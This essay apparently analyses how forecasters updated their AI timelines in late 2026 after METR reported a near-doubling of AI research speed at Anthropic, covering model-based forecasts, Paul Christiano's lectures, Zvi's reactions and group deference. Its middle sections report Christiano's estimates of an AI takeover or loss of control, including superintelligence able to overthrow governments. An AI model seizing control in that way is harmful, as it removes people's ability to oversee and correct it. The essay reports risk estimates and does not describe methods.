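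The first method is the hardest to trust. If you were 80% sure of the model in August and gave the other 20% to a rival theory in which a speed-up this large had a 30% chance, you should be only about 35% sure of the model after seeing the speed-up. You should therefore also be less sure of the futures the model still allows. The group looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion. It also found that requiring the futures to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well moved the date later.

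The simpler methods mostly agree, but several share data. Anthropic supplied the automation figures, and METR's estimate rests on Anthropic's records. If something unusual happened at Anthropic in 2026, it would affect most of the table. Benjamin Todd extended the same automation figures and got nearly full automation of research by the end of 2027. He remarked that this lined up with other methods, though his method partly overlaps with them.

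Todd does seem to have changed his view in response to evidence. Earlier in 2026, he wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. One of his doubts was that Anthropic's Mythos model might owe its performance to an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't sustain. METR's finding about compute directly addressed that doubt.

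### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto from 9 November. He told the audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, with meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says he has no quantitative model behind this and calls any number a subjective opinion.

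In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He didn't give matching figures in November. His "coin flip" was for a world that builds AI in the fastest and easiest way, which he doesn't expect, so it doesn't show how far his overall estimate had moved.

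He was more precise about acceleration. Two months earlier he had thought it 50% likely that AI progress would keep speeding up, and now he thought it about two-thirds likely, though with low confidence. This moved his odds from 1:1 to 2:1, the change you would expect from evidence twice as likely to appear if progress will keep speeding up as if it won't. That is a moderate change compared with the alarm in the lectures.

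He also had reasons that didn't come from METR. The share of a set of ten-hour freelance tasks that AI systems could complete acceptably had risen from less than 2% to about 40% in a year. He thought AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his answer that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but resembles it and attracts far more money and attention.

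The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel summarized Christiano's position as a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Zvi recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Patel also asked why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. One possible answer is that METR measured models that customers couldn't yet buy, in which case revenue should pick up after Anthropic releases them. If it doesn't, there would be reason to doubt that the higher scores mean more useful systems.

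### Zvi and the doubters

Zvi shortened his timeline only a little, because he thought most of the news was old, and he asked what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5. It had also reported a speed-up of 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure of 1.9 times came from adding newer models. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had described engineers producing eight times as much code a day, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

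Confirmation from outsiders is arguably still useful even if the number barely changes, because a company preparing to sell shares has a motive to exaggerate how fast it is moving. Zvi himself noted that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes their finding more persuasive than if they had gone looking for one.

A week after the report, Zvi wrote in *AI #194* that there had been "too much updating". He thought some people were making updates they should have made months earlier, but that this didn't explain all of it. He advised preparing for both an extraordinary 2027 and a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal.

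Others doubted the explanation more than the speed. Naam, the critic of AI trend charts, cited economists who attributed much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Epoch AI had found in April that three of four measures of AI capability were accelerating, and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so reasoning models can explain the later change only if they began improving faster after October 2025.

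Gizmodo's reporter also noted that some AI safety organizations raise funds and that urgency helps them do so, but thought it would be cynical to consider only money. METR had announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

### Independent readings, deference or reactions to one another

Most of the best evidence was missing from the public version, so nobody outside METR and Anthropic could assess it independently. Everyone who accepted the doubled pace was deferring to METR to some extent. They could judge for themselves what a doubled pace would mean for the date, and they disagreed about it. The AI Futures Project thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was more likely than not in 2027. After reading the group's post, Zvi still thought it was less likely than not.

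The six authors' agreement is weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would be, because they work together and named METR's report as their single biggest influence. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for this milestone were more than a year apart in August but fell in the same year by November. Each may have reached 2027 from the new evidence, or they may have partly influenced each other, and the published medians would look the same either way.

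There is clear evidence from August of deference within this circle, and it led to a later forecast. Anthropic's surveys had implied that AI's help with coding was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo instead used a doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose opinions he respects, thought the growth was slower. In the group's simple model, this delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by six months.

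The people involved are also closely connected. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Ajeya Cotra, whom many forum users deferred to in 2022, now works at METR. She publicly read its report as showing that a "dramatic acceleration" had already begun. Christiano told his audience that METR's researchers had reached a conclusion similar to his. Their agreement supports both conclusions, but less than it would if they had come from separate fields with different assumptions.

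Written commitments made beforehand would help separate these explanations. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, from April 2026, is an example. Someone who publishes such a condition and changes their forecast when it is met is probably responding to the evidence. If METR corrected its estimate to 1.3, people who had relied on it should move most of the way back to their earlier forecasts, while Christiano would still have the results in mathematics as evidence. People who stayed at 2027 without giving another reason would probably be following the group.

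New data could test the shared premise. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, and once the company releases its internal models, outsiders can test whether the rise in the index is real. The most useful evidence would come from another company. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI published data in December 2026 on how the perplexity of its base models (a measure of how poorly they predict text) had changed over time. A similar acceleration in that data would suggest that the change wasn't peculiar to Anthropic, although the measure covers only the first stage of training.

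The outcome at the end of 2027 will be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If the AI Futures Project gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 65% chance of arriving by then and Zvi gave it 45%, its failure to arrive would favor Zvi's forecast by only 55 to 35, or about 1.6 to 1. If companies deliberately slow down, as Dario Amodei asked them to in September, the group's forecast no longer applies, and the year could end without testing it.
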